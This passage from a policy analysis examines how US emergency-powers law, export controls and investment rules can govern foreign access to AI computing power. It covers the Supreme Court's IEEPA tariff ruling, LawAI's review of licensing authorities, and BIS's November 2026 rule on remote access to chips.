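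Roberts also applied the major questions doctrine, in a part of his opinion that only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. Under this doctrine, the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress to use a power of extraordinary economic and political significance. Roberts was suspicious because the power to tax belongs to Congress, no earlier president had read IEEPA as authorising tariffs, and the sums were enormous. He declined to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine, or to exempt tariffs on the ground that they affect foreign relations. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) notes that this part of the opinion is not binding precedent.

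Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that presidents have long used tariffs to regulate imports and that courts should not apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs. He also thought it odd that a president could block all goods from China but could not charge a one-dollar tariff on them. The majority answered that the power to impose tariffs is different in kind from the power to ban imports, even if a tariff is milder.

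For compute, that disagreement matters less than the two sides' shared view that IEEPA lets a president ban some trade outright. Roberts gave a ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone as an example of what the law allows, and Kavanaugh took it as undisputed that a president could impose a full embargo. The Court expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports, but its reasoning gives a fairly clear ranking of four controls that a president might place on foreign customers.

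| Control | Support in IEEPA | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | "Investigate", "regulate" and the clause on records | Collects details from Americans |
| Ban on service | "Prevent or prohibit" | May affect protected information; a very broad ban could raise a major question |
| License | IEEPA names licenses as a means of using its powers | Conditions that go beyond the declared threat, or a substantial fee |
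| Charge per unit of compute | "Regulate", which the Court held does not include tariffs | Raises revenue |

This ranking is an inference, since the Court considered only tariffs. The last row is the easiest to predict. A president could probably forbid a Chinese company from renting American AI chips, but could not charge it ten cents for each hour of use. Calling the charge a license fee would not make it lawful. The Supreme Court allowed license fees on imported oil in 1976, but it explained in *Learning Resources* that the oil case involved a different statute with broader wording. A charge on foreigners who rent computers in the United States might also be treated as a tax on exports, which the Constitution bans, although the ban refers to "articles" and may not cover services.

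### What lawyers expect for other uses of IEEPA

Law firms distinguish between restrictions and revenue in much the same way. Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* takes "regulate" to cover the controls typical of emergency sanctions but not measures that raise money. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) calls fees and other charges especially vulnerable. Companies can now also use the major questions doctrine to challenge sanctions and trade controls, the firm adds, but those challenges may not succeed.

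Before the ruling, Smith and Toussaint (2026), two lawyers at Gibson Dunn, expected most of IEEPA's other uses to survive. They reported in *Tariffs and sanctions* that all the justices at the hearing seemed to accept that IEEPA had long supported sanctions, up to a complete ban on trade with a country. But they thought a decision against the tariffs could encourage challenges to sanctions and to Biden's restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology.

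Those investment restrictions are a useful comparison for compute because they also apply IEEPA to AI in a new way. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, considers them among the measures most exposed to the plurality's reasoning. He follows Gorsuch in asking whether the president would have any constitutional power if the statute did not apply. He thinks the president would have none over Americans' private investments abroad. The same could be said of an American company's decision to rent out its servers. The result under Barrett's approach is harder to predict, because she treats the major questions doctrine as part of reading a statute in context rather than as a fixed rule.

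The identity checks would probably survive such a challenge. Roberts compared the tariffs with earlier major questions cases that involved $430 billion in student debt and nearly $50 billion in rental assistance. The checks are modest by comparison, even if they cost far more than Commerce estimated. A ban on renting advanced chips to all foreigners would be more vulnerable. The government could reply that using the statute to restrict foreigners' access to American technology is not new, since presidents relied on it for export controls for 17 years.

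The votes on the major questions doctrine also favor the government. Kagan's group declined to use the doctrine, and Kavanaugh's group would not use it in foreign affairs, so only three justices have applied it to IEEPA. Kagan's group could still find that a particular control exceeds the ordinary meaning of the text, which is probably the greater legal risk for a rule that reaches American customers.

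A legal challenge also needs a willing plaintiff. Importers could sue over the tariffs because they had paid them directly, whereas Del Terzo expects companies subject to export or investment controls to avoid lawsuits that might attract regulators' attention. Cloud providers may be more willing to sue, since their trade group has already set out its legal objections in detail, but they have nothing to challenge until Commerce issues a final rule.

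## LawAI's assessment and what the government has done since

A president might want to control more of AI development than cloud rental. In July 2024, five researchers at LawAI (Bullock, Van Arsdale, Arnold, Maas and Winter) asked how much of a national licensing system for the most capable AI models the government could build under existing law. The system would track and license AI chips and the training of models, and would also license the models' release.

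They concluded that existing law could not supply such a system and that, even if it could, a president should rarely create so large a program without Congress. They went through eleven groups of laws, starting with the most useful. They deliberately included some far-fetched ones, such as a 1934 communications law that might let the president close data centers because computers emit radio waves. They did not estimate how any of these uses would fare in court.

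### Why emergency powers came third

| Authority | What LawAI thought it might do | Use by July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Track chips and training; license chips, training and release | Commerce was collecting reports from AI developers |
| Export controls | License chips, training and release | BIS was licensing chip exports |
| Emergency powers, mainly IEEPA | Track and license chips and training; license release | Commerce had proposed the cloud rule |

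In principle, IEEPA could serve as many aims as the Defense Production Act. LawAI does not explain each law's rank separately, but its descriptions suggest that the ranking depended on whom a law could apply to and how ready it was for use.

The Defense Production Act applies to American companies even when no foreigner is involved. Section 705 lets the president demand information from industry, and by 29 January 2024 Commerce was using it to obtain AI developers' safety test results. Critics objected that the act concerns production, not restriction. LawAI found that argument legally dubious but conceded that the reporting duty was unusual, because earlier administrations had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry.

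Another part of the act lets the president allocate scarce materials and services. In theory, the government could reserve AI chips for companies that met its safety conditions, which would amount to a partial license for training. LawAI thought this unlikely. No president had used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the government used the act to speed up production of masks and ventilators, which is much closer to its traditional purpose.

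Export controls came second because BIS already had a working licensing system, with a list of more than 3,000 controlled items. BIS can also act very quickly. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular export needs a license, and the requirement took effect immediately. Nvidia then modified its A100 and H100 chips to fit under the limits and sold the new versions to China until BIS restricted those too in October 2023.

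Export controls are weakest against software that anyone can download. The regulations generally exempt published software, and in the 1990s courts struck down controls on publishing encryption programs as a violation of free speech. LawAI thought the government might have a better case for restricting model weights, because people cannot read them and they serve only as instructions to a computer.

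IEEPA requires a declared emergency and a foreign party, and LawAI was unsure whether the statute's exceptions for information would cover model weights sent abroad. That uncertainty is probably why LawAI ranked IEEPA below export controls, which BIS could already apply to unpublished software.

Commerce had only proposed the rule requiring cloud providers to check their customers when LawAI described IEEPA as "already in use" for that purpose. LawAI also expected the rule to stop foreign companies from renting the computing power needed to train an advanced model, but the draft only required providers to report such training.

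### Two ways to license models through trade

LawAI's case for doing more with IEEPA starts from the president's power over transactions. If courts read the law's exceptions narrowly, LawAI argues, the president could allow a sale only if the model met safety requirements.

In one, a foreign company would have to take certain safety and security measures before selling a model, or subscriptions to it, in the United States. If the seller is a Chinese developer, the foreign interest is clear because the developer is a party to every contract. Tying the requirement to a declared threat is harder. The 2015 emergency over foreign hacking might justify testing whether the model helps attackers, but it would not justify testing whether it helps make biological weapons.

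The exception for informational materials covers imports as well as exports, so the content of the conditions would matter too. A duty to protect American customers' accounts from intruders would probably pass the purpose test from the TikTok case, but a rule about what the model may tell its users would look much more like control of information. A condition on sales would not cover developers that give their weights away, so the president would also have to restrict free downloads to reach them.

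In LawAI's other example, American developers would have to put their models through a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. Because IEEPA applies only to the foreign sales, a developer whose model failed the evaluation could still sell it to Americans.

However, few large developers would want to give up their foreign customers, and most would rather sell one model everywhere, so the evaluation would influence what they released in the United States. That makes the idea attractive as safety policy but harder to defend in court, because a judge might conclude that the president was using foreign sales to regulate a domestic business. The president would also have to name a threat that comes largely from abroad. Misuse by foreign hackers would qualify, but an accident caused by a flaw in an American model probably would not. After *Learning Resources*, the president also could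 not tax the subscriptions to pay for the evaluations.

The condition on foreign sellers has the stronger legal basis of the two. Neither would let the government require a license for training itself, which was central to the system LawAI had in mind.

*The White House*, by the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, also lists IEEPA and the Defense Production Act among the powers a president could use on AI. The two groups want faster action than LawAI does and argue that agencies should not wait for Congress, although they describe their proposals as options that need further vetting. They also worry about a wider range of harms, including biased hiring software and the surveillance of workers.

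Conditions on federal grants and contracts suit those harms better than IEEPA does, because they can cover a purely American employer. Federal contractors employ one in five American workers, by the institute's count. LawAI ranked funding conditions fourth, just behind emergency powers, and noted that a company could escape them by refusing federal money.

### The cloud gap in export controls

BIS did not treat renting a chip through the cloud as exporting it, so foreign developers could rent chips they could not buy. In January 2009, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014. For example, a Chinese company could run its software on a chip in Malaysia and receive the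 results. The chip stayed in Malaysia, so nobody had exported it to China.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let Commerce control remote access. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it still needed Senate approval.

That month the government also addressed a small part of the problem through export licenses. A rule in the Federal Register set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China, and it required the buyer to have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This made customer checks part of a binding American rule on AI chips, but under export control law and only for buyers who wanted a license.

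In June BIS clarified that exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company anywhere outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the controls by building its own data center in Malaysia. It could still rent computing power from a Malaysian company's data center, because the guidance concerned chips destined for the Chinese company itself.

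The gap was still open on 26 June, when Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. The bill would allow cloud providers to report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily, IANS reported in *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The 2024 draft rule would have required providers to report foreign training runs whether or not they suspected misuse.

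### The rule of November 2026

BIS itself narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026, when an interim final rule took effect. Such a rule binds companies before the agency has finished collecting comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

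"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and the threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

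This threshold is far lower than the interim test in Biden's order, which required a cluster of about 100,000 H100s. At full speed, 750 H100s would take more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations in that test. The requirement is also stricter, because the supplier must get permission rather than just file a report.

The new rule applies whether or not the customer is training a model. A data center that lets a Chinese company run finished models on 1,000 H100s also exceeds the limit. This avoids one of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's objections to the 2024 draft, that providers cannot see what customers do with their machines. But an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies raises the same problem, because someone has to establish that the customer is running one.

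An operator might try to stay under the limit by spreading Chinese customers across several sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts data centers as one if they share resources and balance work as a single system. Sites that operate separately could still each fall below the limit, although a customer would find it harder to train one large model across them.

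The license requirement also applies after chips are first sold. If a data center in Singapore bought chips for local customers and later gave a Chinese company access above the threshold, that change of use could require a license. Centers that already served such companies when the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements are open to dispute.

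To comply, suppliers and data centers have to find out who owns their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls for "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries. These checks resemble the customer identification program in the 2024 draft, but the bureau now wants them for a narrower purpose and in a different place.

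#### Legal basis

The November rule amends the Export Administration Regulations, which rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act gives Commerce its own power to license exports, so Commerce did not need a presidential emergency or an argument that the computing power served hackers. The published list of authorities for the regulations has long included IEEPA too, because presidents once used emergencies to keep export controls in force.

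That act also exempts export control rules from the ordinary duty to seek public comment in advance and from the usual route for challenging an agency in court, which TikTok and users of Tornado Cash had used to attack measures under IEEPA. These exemptions are a considerable advantage for a government that expects lawsuits.

A challenger could still ask why the House voted to add remote access to the 2018 act if Commerce could already control it. The government would probably answer that the rule regulates the supply and use of chips, which the act already covers, and does not regulate the rental contract. Wiley similarly reads the rule as substantially narrowing the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

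The drafting was unusual too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

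#### Data centers inside the United States

Data centers in the United States appear to remain outside the rule. BIS refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary and to "third countries" in its announcement. The license requirement applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, although Morrison Foerster calls it worldwide. Export control law defines an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country. If an American company buys 10,000 chips from an American supplier and installs them in Virginia, none of these has happened, so a Chinese company could rent all 10,000 from Beijing without triggering the new requirement.

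The identity checks in Trump's 2021 order were designed for this kind of rental, but they would only identify the customer to the provider. To forbid the rental, the president could use IEEPA's power to prohibit transactions, probably with a new emergency declaration, or Congress could pass the Remote Access Security Act.

The Brazilian software company from the earlier example can also keep renting from Virginia, because it is not Chinese-owned. But it is now harder for a data center company in Brazil, because the same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. BIS considers the risk of smuggling or other diversion higher in those countries. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly.

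### Control over models and investment

LawAI predicted in 2024 that the government would soon find new uses for export controls on AI. In January 2025, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce this framework, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule removed the category for weights.

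By then, Commerce had shown that it could stop a release without enforcing that framework. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Trump had issued an executive order the same month for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government early access to new models, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

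This is close to the control over release that LawAI had described, but it relied on export control law and affected an American company's own products. LawAI's example of requiring evaluations before foreign sales would have applied to similar companies under IEEPA, but the government would have needed a declared emergency and had to work within the statute's exceptions for information.

The government has had more success using IEEPA to restrict investment, a use that LawAI didn't cover in a separate section. In August 2023 Biden declared an emergency over China's development of sensitive technologies and told the Treasury to restrict American investment in them. The Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025. Among other things, it bans many American investments in Chinese companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and requires investors to report some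 deals involving smaller systems. Unlike the cloud rule, it became a binding control based on how much compute a foreign developer uses, although it restricts the developer's funding rather than its access to compute.

In December 2025 Congress gave the investment program its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, so the program no longer needs a president to renew an emergency every year. Trump renewed the emergency anyway in August 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).
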